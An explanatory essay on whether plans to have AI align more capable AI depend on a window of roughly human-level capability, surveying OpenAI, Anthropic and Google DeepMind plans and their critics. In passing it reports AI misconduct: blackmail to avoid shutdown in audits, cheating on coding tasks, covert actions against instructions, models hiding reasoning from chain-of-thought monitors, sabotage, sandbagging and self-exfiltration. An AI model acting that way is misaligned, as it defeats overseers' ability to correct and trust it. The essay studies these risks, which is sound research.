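# Whether automated-alignment plans need a stable period of roughly human-level AI

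## The plan to have AI align AI, and the objection from speed

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody can check its work. Several companies that build the most capable AI plan to delegate much of the research on alignment to AI. They would build a system about as good at alignment research as a competent human, satisfy themselves that they can trust it, and have it work out how to align a more capable system, which would then help align the next. Rob Wiblin, who interviews AI risk researchers on a podcast, calls this the safety plan of every major AI company. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls it a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task.

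The objection from speed is older than the plan. If AI improves quickly, it may be about as good as a human researcher for only a short time, and may soon afterwards be too powerful for anyone to correct. The AI researcher the plan relies on would then not have time to finish its work. Some critics go further and doubt that any AI could be both useful enough for the job and weak enough to be safe.

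### Why human supervision gives out

One standard way to align a chatbot is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training makes the model give more answers like the ones they rated highly. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Jan Leike, who was then co-leading OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, said in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan 2023) that the method would not scale for this reason. People already overlook bugs in ordinary code. An AI system doing the work of millions of researchers would produce far more than anyone could read, and its work would be harder to judge than ordinary code.

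Raters can also be fooled. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment* uses AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell an honest candidate from a clever swindler, because the swindler could pass any test the child sets. Sufficiently capable AI might deceive its testers in the same way. Training on human ratings arguably makes this worse, because it rewards whatever looks good to the raters.

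How much this matters depends on the task. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to be cleverer than the system that wrote it to verify it. Much of alignment research can't be checked this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes many of its tasks as "fuzzy", meaning that they lack clear success criteria and that people make systematic errors when judging them.

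So developers need better methods of supervision than they have, and few researchers are looking for them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, explains the appeal of delegation through two feedback loops: better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, and safe access to better AI can also speed up the work of making AI safe. If machines do the capability research while people do the safety research, capability will advance faster than safety unless somebody restrains it. Leike made the same case in terms of recruitment, arguing that finding more human researchers is slow, whereas adding more AI takes only more chips.

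### The plan in three steps

The plan begins with an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research with little or no human direction. Developers want it to be roughly human-level, meaning about as good as a competent human researcher at alignment research tasks, though better or worse at other things. Leike imagined AI taking over the work one kind of task at a time, rather than replacing employees one by one. Developers would hand over tasks such as writing the code for an experiment or suggesting what to try next, until AI did at least 99 per cent of the work.

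The plan aims for human-level AI, even though more capable AI could do more, because the lower target is supposed to keep the first alignment problem manageable. Leike hoped that a human-level AI researcher would not work in ways wildly different from a person's, so that extensions of existing methods could align it. Developers would get more research done by running many copies. Since the system would not have to compete in any market, they could also break its work into small steps that they can supervise, and accept the loss of efficiency.

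In 2023 this was a hope. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes working systems under the same name, built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Each system devises training methods to reduce one known failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The experimenters judge these methods by benchmarks they chose beforehand, so this work is among the easier parts of alignment research to check.

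Next, developers must establish that they can trust the AI researcher. Leike compared a system that honestly tries to do good alignment research with one that pretends to while it waits for a chance to take power or copy itself out of its developers' computers. The two might look identical from outside. The pretender could recommend alignment techniques that gave it, or some related system, more power once people adopted them. Rewarding research that looks good will not tell the two apart, so Leike wanted separate validation methods, such as searching a model's internal workings for signs of a hidden plan. Developers would keep these methods out of training and use them only as tests. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the project Leike was describing, proposed checking the tests by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the tests caught them.

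The trusted AI researcher then helps people build or align its successor, the next, more capable generation of AI. Leike expected a human-level system to start by working out how to align "the next iteration of itself", not superintelligence. That successor would then bring more brainpower to aligning the generation after it. Each generation has to bridge a much smaller gap than the one between people and superintelligence. But each step also involves a handover, when people rely on one generation's research and judgement to trust its successor, and a mistake at one handover can carry over to later generations.

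Filan argued to Leike that a useful AI alignment researcher would have to be creative, able to plan, and expert in the ways AI goes wrong. He asked what would be left for such a system to solve if developers could already align it. Leike answered that the order in which AI acquires these skills is an empirical question, and that superintelligence would pose further problems that a human-level system does not. This is a fair reply, but it means that the plan saves work only if the first system is much easier to align than the last.

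### Humanville Station

The plan relies on AI doing useful work while it is near human level. Some early writers on machine intelligence expected AI to pass through that level quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would design better machines than people can. He thought human intelligence would soon be far behind.

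This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI designs and builds its own successors, each better at doing so than the last. Fortune (2026) reports that many AI companies are pursuing it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 of a strong expectation that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is close to the plan to have AI align AI, except that Good's machine would already be above human level.

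Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, quotes Good and gives the worry its best-known image, in which human-level machine intelligence is a stop on a railway line, superhuman intelligence is a short distance farther on, and the train "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*, had already argued that however long it takes to reach human level, the step beyond it will probably be much quicker, taking weeks or even hours in one scenario. He gives some of the reasoning in a later talk, which Haas (2015) quotes at length in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* The distance between a dull person and Einstein looks enormous to people, but it is small on a scale that starts at zero and runs up through mice and chimpanzees.

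These passages raise a possibility, but they are weak evidence for any particular speed. The point about Einstein concerns distance, and a short distance implies a short time only if progress does not get harder along that stretch. The image also treats intelligence as a single scale, whereas Leike and Filan were already discussing models that knew more facts than any person but did arithmetic worse than a person with pen and paper. Such a system reaches human level at different times on different tasks.

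### The objection in premises

The plan does not depend on the human range as such. It depends on what can be called the window: the range of capability in which AI can greatly help alignment research but cannot yet overpower human safeguards. (Carlsmith's name for much the same zone is the "sweet spot".) The difficulty of the research fixes the lower end. The upper end depends on the safeguards as well as on the AI. Neither has to fall where an average person, or even an average researcher, happens to stand. In these terms the objection runs:

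1. The plan works only if there is a window.
2. AI must stay in the window long enough for people, with its help, to do the alignment research, check it and apply it to the successor.
3. AI may cross the window faster than that, or there may be no window.
4. So the plan may fail.

The first premise depends on developers not knowing from the outset that their AI is trustworthy. If they knew, they could use it at any level of capability. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, Wiblin's podcast, that the usual version of the plan assumes they do not know. AI below the window adds little to the research. With AI above it, people depend on the AI choosing not to take control, even though the research that might justify this dependence is unfinished. The window therefore has to last only until developers have good grounds for trusting AI that could overpower them.

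Cotra is fairly optimistic about the plan and accepts the second premise too. She thinks people must be able to notice the window as they approach it, and that it must last at least six months or a year even without drastic efforts to slow down. She says the plan does not work if AI goes from some threshold of generality to extreme superintelligence within days or weeks. Her other bad case is that AI might gradually become superb at making AI more capable while remaining poor at everything else, including safety research. Developers could then watch the acceleration for six months or a year without having any system useful to them.

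Supporters and critics can therefore agree on the form of the argument, but they disagree about how likely the third premise is and how long "long enough" would be. On the second point, speed can support the plan as well as count against it. Leike told Filan that a fast takeoff, meaning a very rapid rise in capability, was reasonably likely. He took this as a reason for the plan, because only automated researchers, doing the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week, might be able to keep up.

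Besides leaving less time for alignment research, a rapid gain in general capability might undo the alignment a system already has. Nate Soares, a prominent critic of such plans, calls this a "sharp left turn". Some objections would apply even if the transition were slow. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises the problem of errors that reviewers fail to detect even when the AI is not trying to sabotage anything. Extra months help with that only if the reviewers have some way of finding the errors.

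### Three meanings of "a stable period"

The claim that the plan needs a stable period can mean three things. It can mean that a window has to exist, with some range of capability between "too weak to help" and "too strong to contain". The size of that range is the window's width. It can also mean that the window has to last long enough, where its duration is the calendar time that the most capable AI spends inside it. Or it can mean that capability has to be held, which is deliberately keeping it at one level for a while as safety work continues. Carlsmith draws nearly the same distinctions when he separates the size of the sweet spot from the default speed of progress and from people's ability to slow down if they try. Everyday usage blurs them. For example, Cotra uses "narrow window" to mean a short one, and her examples are in months and years.

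An invented scale shows how far width and duration can come apart. Suppose that one could measure capability in points, and that the window runs from 100 to 200. If AI gains 50 points a month, it is through in two months. Now suppose that the window runs only from 100 to 110, but that AI gains one point a month. This window is a tenth as wide, and AI spends ten months in it. At a steady speed,

duration = (width ÷ speed) + time spent holding.

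Recursive self-improvement would make AI progress accelerate during the window. If the speed doubled at the midpoint of the wide window, crossing it would take a month and a half instead of two months. A year's halt would extend the duration of either window by twelve months without increasing its width. If there is no window, a halt would not help, because AI would be of little use at any level where it was still safe to stop. Stronger safeguards widen the window by raising its upper end, so its width depends partly on the people containing the AI.

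By this account, the plan needs a range of capability with some width, and AI must stay within it for at least as long as the work takes. Capability can keep rising during this "stable" period, and a halt is needed only if AI would otherwise cross the range too fast. Cotra considers a pause compatible with the plan and hopes developers will pause, because she thinks the twelve months she expects by default are not enough. But she would rather capability rose gradually over ten or twenty years than stopped for ten years and then jumped.

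## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they will do

None of the three companies has said how long its plan needs AI to stay near human level. OpenAI barely addressed the question in its early plans. Researchers at Anthropic describe a phase in which human-level AI does much of the safety research, and warn that this phase may be short. Google DeepMind says that it does not rely on slow progress.

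### OpenAI's plans of 2022 and 2023

In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that an alignment method that works at every level of capability is probably very hard to find. They proposed building and aligning a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and having it look for better methods. Human researchers would gradually move from producing research to reviewing the AI's work, which the three thought was much easier. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he was optimistic for the same reason.

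Leike called such a system a "minimal viable product" for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to release. People would not need fundamentally new ideas of their own, as long as they could recognise a good one when the AI produced it.

In the 2022 plan, Leike, Schulman and Wu expected the transition from the models of that time to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to be "somewhat continuous". If it was not, most lessons from weak models might not carry over to strong ones. A continuous transition could still be fast, since small steps can follow one another quickly.

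They also gave reasons to think there would be a window in which AI could help with alignment research without being too dangerous. They said an AI researcher needs human-level ability only in the fields that alignment research draws on, so it could be narrower than a person and easier to align than a fully general system. Language models were also not independent agents by default and would not need unrestricted internet access for this work. But they listed among the plan's limitations the possibility that even the least capable models that can help might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. In that case, they said, AI would not help much with alignment.

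Leike also saw a risk that by the time AI could contribute much to alignment, it would already be automating the research that makes AI more capable, because most of the daily work in experimental alignment research resembles other machine-learning research. He argued that this automation was probably coming anyway, so building an alignment researcher would not change the overall rate of progress. That may reassure people who feared the project would speed up AI, but it gives no reason to think the alignment work would be finished in time.

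In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist. The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its efforts and align superintelligence in stages.

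To align that first AI researcher, the team would first need to develop a training method that works on tasks people find hard to judge. It would use AI to help evaluate other AI, and study how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't. The team would then validate the trained model and run stress tests on deliberately misaligned ones.

The four years were a schedule for the research, not an estimate of how long AI would stay at human level. OpenAI did not say how much of that time it meant to spend building the AI researcher and how much using it. In a footnote, it said it had chosen the harder target of superintelligence over AGI because it was very uncertain how fast the technology would develop. That is a sensible precaution, but OpenAI still meant to reach the target using a human-level system, and needed time to use it. It also said that a solution would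 have to come with evidence that convinced the machine learning and safety community. People would have to read and argue over that evidence, and more computing power would not speed this up much.

OpenAI dissolved the team after about ten months, when Sutskever and Leike left the company in May 2024. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised computing power. It instead received an ordinary allocation that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One of them said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent a year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little at first and most of it in the last year.

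Leike hoped to keep up with rapid progress by turning computing power into alignment research. A company can do that only with the chips it sets aside for it, and it can use the same chips to train a more capable model.

### From alignment researcher to AI researcher

OpenAI kept trying to automate research but broadened its goal. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set targets of an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

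OpenAI says it has reached the first target, an "intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. People also still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

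In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an automated researcher as an early step towards a solution due by July 2027, the end of the team's four years. OpenAI now expects to have a full AI researcher in March 2028, eight months after that deadline. It has not said how long it would work with a system of that level before building a better one.

OpenAI's wider target, an automated AI researcher, also affects how much time there is for alignment. OpenAI points out that such a system can also do alignment research, which is probably right as far as the skills go. But the same system will speed up capability research, which leaves less time for alignment unless OpenAI restricts what the system works on. Leike treated this speedup as a side effect in 2022, but it is now part of OpenAI's plan.

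OpenAI also no longer assumes that there will be enough time. It says that it does not yet know how to reach aligned, full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it cannot count on alignment and safety keeping pace with capability. It says it will slow down or stop, as it did with some training in the summer of 2026, if it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. In *Hello World*, a post on its blog for alignment researchers, OpenAI also asks whether the whole field should slow down as it nears recursive self-improvement.

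OpenAI's chief scientist is even more worried. In *An Alien Mind*, published on the same day as the research report, Pachocki (2026) says the company's most urgent aim is to build an automated AI researcher that it can use to work on alignment, while keeping people in the self-improvement loop. But he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

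One of his reasons is that chain-of-thought monitoring, the method OpenAI is mainly counting on to check how its models behave, is becoming less reliable. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI tries not to train on those steps directly, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

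He also says that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and are unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. This is a difficulty for a plan that proceeds by generations, because people would want such a theory before trusting a more powerful AI. He adds that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than others. If so, AI may become good at much of capability research before it is good at the parts of alignment that are hard to measure, which would be a mild form of one of the bad cases Cotra described.

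Pachocki observes that progress on alignment has generally come with progress in AI as a whole. For example, training on human feedback was key to the early AI assistants, and monitoring a chain of thought became possible only with models that reason in words. He wants automated research to produce more such methods, so he does not conclude that AI should simply stop where it is. He does want developers to coordinate on slowing down for as long as it takes to build confidence in the methods. No one could set the length of this slowdown in advance, since it would last until the evidence was good enough.

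### Anthropic's homework phase

Anthropic's researchers have been more explicit about the window. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group there, set out what a company like Anthropic would need to do for the development of superhuman AI to go well. He stressed that none of it was a firm commitment by Anthropic, and that most people at the company would disagree with at least a few major points.

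Bowman divides the future into three phases: preparation, "Making the AI Do Our Homework", and life with broadly superhuman AI. The homework phase starts when the best models could replace a person in any job that people can do remotely, including AI research. AI then greatly speeds up work on both capability and safety, mostly in ways that people can at least loosely follow. Bowman defines the phase as ending before AI research is automated enough to set off runaway self-improvement, which he calls an intelligence explosion. He therefore assumes that there is a window, though not necessarily a long one. He expects the phase to begin gradually but says it may end abruptly, with substantially superhuman systems perhaps only months or years behind human-level ones.

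Bowman says that before this period ends, developers must have solved the core problems of alignment "fully, perfectly", or else an almost equally hard problem such as corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction and does not resist being shut down. Otherwise, a misaligned superhuman system could quickly undermine their safeguards. He expects human-level automated researchers to do much of this work. He lists no tasks for after this period because he thinks it will then be too late to recover from major errors.

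Bowman wants to prepare early in case the phase is short. Most of the work on his list comes before human-level AI arrives, including plans for pausing development and safeguards that hold even if an AI is trying to do harm. One commenter on the post thought this was not enough, because they saw few plausible research projects that might solve alignment perfectly. They wanted developers to plan for a delay of perhaps five years or more between human-level and wildly superhuman AI.

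A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argues that the preparation will probably be incomplete. By the time researchers depend on such models, they probably won't know whether an apparently successful alignment process really worked, and they are even less likely to know that they know. If the models are then inclined to sabotage research or deliberately hold back effort, developers will either lose the help of their best tools or trust them by mistake.

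Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, was more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), published in January, he argued that developers need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, so that they do not have to align superintelligence directly. He thought such a model was near. During 2025, Anthropic's AI, Claude, had taken over writing almost all of the research code and doing most of the transcript reading.

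Leike's optimism rests largely on automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly on these audits between May and November 2025. Harmful independent action, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, fell to roughly zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike calls the audits very imperfect, and says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what the models produce. They could still understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, since alignment research is their own field. But he reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, which he says include automated alignment research, despite much of a year's effort. His suggested workarounds include focusing on problems where progress is measurable, and having AI try many ideas and replicate the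 interesting results several times.

Leike expects the AI researcher to emerge from many small improvements to existing models, which would let Anthropic adapt its safeguards as it goes. But he also writes that recursive self-improvement has begun and, as critics warn, that capabilities might improve so much faster that "we might not have much time" to work out how to align superintelligence. His only remedy is to get on with the work. He argues that if people can solve the problem at all, an AI researcher as good as them can solve it too, but this leaves open how long that would take. If human researchers would need thirty years, the plan depends on how far many fast copies of the AI could shorten that.

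In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark discuss how fast AI might progress and describe three possible futures. In one, progress stalls near today's level. This would provide a stable period without anyone having to arrange it and give society the most time to adapt, but they think it is unlikely. In another, AI does a large part of AI development while people still set the direction and judge the results. They think the world is probably heading there, and Bowman's homework phase would fall within this future.

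The remaining possibility is full recursive self-improvement, in which the pace of progress depends on how much computing power is available and how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently. Favaro and Clark say that how to solve alignment in that case is among the things they are least certain about. The models might be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people had missed, or wise enough to halt development if they could not. Alternatively, the rare misalignment in today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. Favaro and Clark add that people might not manage to build the tools they would need to detect which of these was happening. The hopeful outcome therefore depends heavily on how well aligned the models already are when they take over AI development, and Bowman wanted that alignment work done in the homework phase.

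Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing if AI moves too fast. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that a pause by one company alone would mainly change who is in the lead. Extra time under this approach depends largely on Anthropic's competitors, whereas OpenAI has said that it will stop if its own safeguards fall short.

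### Google DeepMind: small steps at any speed

Google DeepMind answers the objection most directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind the company's approach. The researchers find it plausible that recursive self-improvement will leave very little calendar time for noticing and fixing problems. They say they rely on "approximate continuity", the assumption that gradual increases in computing power and research effort bring no large jumps in general capability, but not on any limit to how fast AI progresses in calendar time.

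Shah and colleagues give priority to measures that a developer can add quickly to existing training methods whenever dangerous capabilities appear. They contrast their approach with OpenAI's because they regard automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as the primary goal. They say, however, that developers could specialise their approach to produce an AI safety researcher.

The main example is oversight, where two copies of a model might each show a human judge flaws in the other's answers. The criticism improves as the model does, so the approach does not obviously require a pause at human level. Shah and colleagues think this could work for AI moderately more capable than its overseers, even if it would fail for superintelligence.

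For anything much beyond that, their plan is similar to OpenAI's. They believe that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in safety for safety to keep up, and they expect the transition to be a period of elevated risk in which people must make decisions quickly. They expect to depend on "bootstrapping", their name for having aligned AI align its successors, if anyone develops superintelligence.

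They add that containing an AI is not enough for bootstrapping. Monitoring and security might stop a misaligned system from causing a catastrophe, but they would not make it try its best to align its successor. People may also find it hard to spot sabotage in novel research. On this view, an AI too weak to overpower its safeguards may still be of little use for the most important part of the research.

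Doing without slow progress has a price. Shah and colleagues expect to foresee new risks before they arise as long as safety research accelerates alongside capability research. So their approach needs safety research to keep up, however fast that turns out to be. In simple terms:

safety work done per step = safety work done now × (speed-up of safety research ÷ speed-up of capability research).

Suppose a step in capability takes twelve months today, and researchers need all twelve to prepare for it. If AI makes both capability and safety research ten times faster, the step takes about five weeks, but researchers still complete twelve months' worth of safety work. If safety research becomes only five times faster, they complete six months' worth, half of what they need. Anything that does not speed up, such as people deliberating over whether to go ahead, has to fit into the five weeks.

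Shah and colleagues think that for now AI will probably speed up capability and safety research about equally, because the two share tasks such as implementing experiments and building datasets. They say the longer term is hard to predict, and that developers may need to invest more in applying AI to safety if it turns out to speed up capability research more. The paper leaves out governance, which they consider at least as important as the technical work, so it does not discuss when a developer should slow down.

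| Developer | Intended AI researcher | Assumption about pace | If the pace is too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022–23 | Roughly human-level alignment researcher | Somewhat continuous progress at an uncertain speed; four years for the research | No specific response |
| OpenAI, 2026 | AI researcher for both capability and alignment, by March 2028 | Rapid progress may continue, and alignment may not keep up | Slow or stop if the risk is unacceptable; Pachocki also wants coordinated slowdowns |
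| Anthropic, 2024–26 | A model as good as its own researchers at alignment, and more trusted | Gradual arrival at human level, then possibly a sudden acceleration | Prepare early; slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably do so |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not the main aim, though the approach can be specialised to produce one | No limit on calendar speed, but no large jumps in capability | Use more AI in safety research |

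## Whether any AI is capable enough to help and too weak to take over

OpenAI's 2022 plan listed among its limitations that the least capable AI able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use. Several critics think it would be, in which case no AI would be both capable enough to help and safe enough to use. The best answer from the developers' side is that the skills that make AI useful for alignment research differ from those that make it dangerous, and that AI may acquire the useful ones earlier.

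### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Carlsmith's sweet spot is similar to the window, but he defines it more precisely. AI in the sweet spot can radically improve how people handle the alignment problem, if they can get it to do the work, but any attempt it could make to disempower humanity would have at most a trivial chance of succeeding against people's countermeasures.

Besides alignment research, he thinks AI could help people judge how risky a new system is and help rival developers reach agreements that they can verify. AI might be able to do some of this earlier than the rest, so there may be several windows that open at different levels of capability. The condition about disempowerment concerns only what AI is able to do, so a hostile AI could still be in the sweet spot if it were too weak to disempower humans.

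Carlsmith calls the range of capability past the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity. He thinks useful work could continue there, but only if people had learned enough about shaping an AI's motives to rely on them. The danger is greater if a few copies of an AI could take over than if a great many would have to cooperate. It is also greater if there are many ways to take over, because an AI with scruples about most of them might still accept one.

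Carlsmith describes three ways in which people might get no benefit from a sweet spot, where AI can help radically but can't take over. First, the sweet spot may not exist, if any AI that can help radically can also take over. AI might even be able to take over before it can help radically. Second, AI may pass through the sweet spot too fast for it to make a difference. Third, AI may spend plenty of time there, but people may fail to get useful work from it because they can't tell good work from bad, or because the AI sabotages the work or holds back. He does not think it is clear that people will benefit from a sweet spot, especially for long.

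One commenter on the essay objected that capability is not really a single quantity, though treating it as one is reasonable in a simple model. The commenter added that the most capable AI a company could use safely if it did everything right may be far more capable than the one it could use safely in practice. Carlsmith replied that he had left out such complications for simplicity. But both complications matter a good deal for the width of the window. A careless company has a narrower window than a careful one with the same AI, and an AI with uneven skills may be above the window in some skills and below it in others.

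### The argument that there is no window

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case that no AI will be both capable enough to help and too weak to take over in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement, they write that people who attack alignment directly usually end up needing to understand far more about intelligence and how to build it. Scientists have made only a little progress on that in seventy years. An AI that could complete that work, they argue, would be smart enough to be strategic and deceptive.

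Yudkowsky and Soares are blunter in the book itself. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, joshc's critical reply on the Alignment Forum, quotes the relevant passage. In it, they say that a merely human-level AI could not solve alignment, and would admit this if it were honest. They argue that the job needs AI that surpasses humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should build or trust such an AI before solving alignment. On this view, AI becomes too dangerous to use before it becomes capable enough to do the job, so there is no window in which it could safely help.

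The skills an AI needs for alignment research could also make it dangerous. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024) classes alignment research with novel science, as work that takes a lot of effort, aims at particular outcomes and runs into new and varied obstacles. A system that is good at getting round unforeseen obstacles could get round human safeguards too. Yudkowsky argues that the danger comes from how powerful the work is, largely regardless of how the AI does it. The If Anyone Builds It website similarly argues about AI in general that actions that seem benign can still require dangerous capabilities.

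The argument's claim that an AI well beyond any human genius would be too dangerous to use without knowing its motives is plausible, but there is much less evidence for its claim that alignment needs such an AI. Seventy years of slow progress in understanding intelligence does not show how hard alignment would be for a large, well-equipped effort, because there has never been one. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz was deeply sceptical of OpenAI's plan, but even he saw no strong evidence that a shortage of intelligence was holding alignment back, since only hundreds of people were working on it and nobody had yet devoted computing power to it on an industrial scale.

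Leike, replying to Mowshowitz in the comments, posed a dilemma for anyone who thinks human-level AI is not enough to solve alignment. If the smartest people could solve it, an AI as smart as they are should be able to as well. If they could not, no plan that relies on human researchers would work either. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the second possibility. According to a statement that Carlsmith quotes, they thought as of early 2024 that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence, but should first enhance human minds and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted.

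In his reply to the book, joshc also denies that the work needs an AI smarter than any genius. He thinks AI agents would be enough if people could trust them with year-long machine-learning research tasks. Thousands of them working together might be smarter as a group than any individual, but he doubts that a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over. Commenters replied that an agent people could trust for a year would be more like a solution to alignment than a starting point. One pointed out that Anthropic's Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, and warned against mistaking systems that are not yet dangerous for systems that are aligned.

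By this stage the commenters are objecting that developers would need a trustworthy AI before they had learned how to make one. The two sides are no longer arguing about whether the research needs superhuman intelligence.

### Whether alignment has to come first

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and his co-authors (2024) call this an "ordering error". In a passage Carlsmith quotes, they say "we first need to achieve alignment to safely and effectively leverage AIs". They complain that in such plans alignment gets solved somewhere along the way, without anyone proposing how. In 2023, Leahy had made a similar objection to OpenAI's plan, telling Reuters that the first human-level AI could run amok before anyone could make it work on safety.

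In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Leike told Leahy that alignment is not all or nothing. He said it is much easier to make a roughly human-level system aligned enough to work on alignment than to solve alignment once and for all. Leahy called this a sensible point. Leike also compared the plan to writing the first compiler, a program that translates a programming language into the machine code a computer runs. Writing a modern compiler entirely in machine code would be madness, so programmers wrote a minimal one that way and used it to compile a better version written mostly in the new language.

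The comparison with early compilers shows that the plan is not circular. It helps less with the question of trust, because an AI, unlike an early compiler, might try to hide its faults from the people testing it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a version of the plan in which developers confirm that their first AI agents are not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Leahy and his co-authors think developers have skipped that confirmation.

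There is some evidence on this, but not enough. Commenters on joshc's post argued over 2025 tests in which OpenAI's models sometimes took covert actions against instructions. One thought the models were obviously scheming. joshc replied that most of the tests found misbehaviour only rarely, and that in some of the others it was unclear what the model was supposed to do. One of the researchers behind the tests mostly agreed that current models were not consistent schemers. This is mildly encouraging about those models, but more capable ones could be different.

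Leahy and his co-authors say that alignment must come first if people are to use AI both safely and effectively, but safety and effectiveness need separate answers. In the sweet spot, where an AI is capable enough to help but too weak to take over, safety depends on safeguards, so people can use the AI without catastrophe even if it isn't aligned. Using it effectively is harder. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets out what people would have to do to get good research from an AI that is actively scheming. They would have to check that its work was as good as a top human's and free of sabotage, stop it from deliberately underperforming, and block its other options, such as copying itself to outside computers or manipulating staff.

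Carlsmith says that this prospect should scare people, and that their first response should be to look for a different plan. If developers do it at all, he wants it to last only until they have enough research to rule out scheming in later systems. He is more hopeful about getting experimental work this way than conceptual work, which people can judge only by thinking about it. That distinction seems right, because the ordering objection is much weaker against an AI that runs experiments people can repeat than against one whose theoretical arguments they have to take partly on trust.

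### Aiming for human level

Mowshowitz asked what made OpenAI think it could hit "the at best rather narrow window of human intelligence". He thought that an AI below the window would be no use, and that developers could not align one above it and might not realise this until too late. He also doubted that "human-level" described anything real, because AI's abilities are distributed so differently from people's. Leahy asked how OpenAI would ensure that its AI was human-level "and no more", and said that his verdict on the plan depended on the answer.

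Leike replied to Mowshowitz that AI was moving through the range of human intelligence relatively slowly. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did better than some people and worse than others on many tasks, and he put it at about the level of a well-read undergraduate. He said developers could measure how abilities grew with model size, and so be ready to use models for alignment as soon as they became useful. He expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research "as long as they are sufficiently aligned".

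This reply is partly about how long the window lasts, and it doesn't address Mowshowitz's other worry. He thought that alignment was not a narrow, safe domain that anyone could isolate, and that an AI able to do alignment research at human level would also be a human-level capability researcher and probably a general intelligence. If so, developers could not avoid the dangerous skills by building an AI only for alignment research.

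### Useful skills and dangerous skills

Leike had a better argument, which does not depend on hitting a particular level of intelligence. He told Filan that an AI knowing many facts is less frightening than one with specific skills, such as keeping up a coherent lie, breaking through its developers' security to copy itself elsewhere, or persuading an engineer to copy it. Developers can measure these skills separately from how much a model helps with alignment research. There is a window for automating that research if models become very helpful with it while their dangerous skills are still weak.

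In an extreme case, an AI can be capable enough to help and too weak to take over. Leike's example, in an earlier essay that Mowshowitz discusses, is an AI that only proves theorems. People could check its proofs, and the proofs could speed up mathematical work on alignment and help find security holes in software. Mowshowitz agreed that such a system could be useful without being dangerous, but he asked why anyone would then describe the goal as a human-level researcher. Somebody or something would still have to do the parts of alignment research that require reasoning about how to bring about a result in the world.

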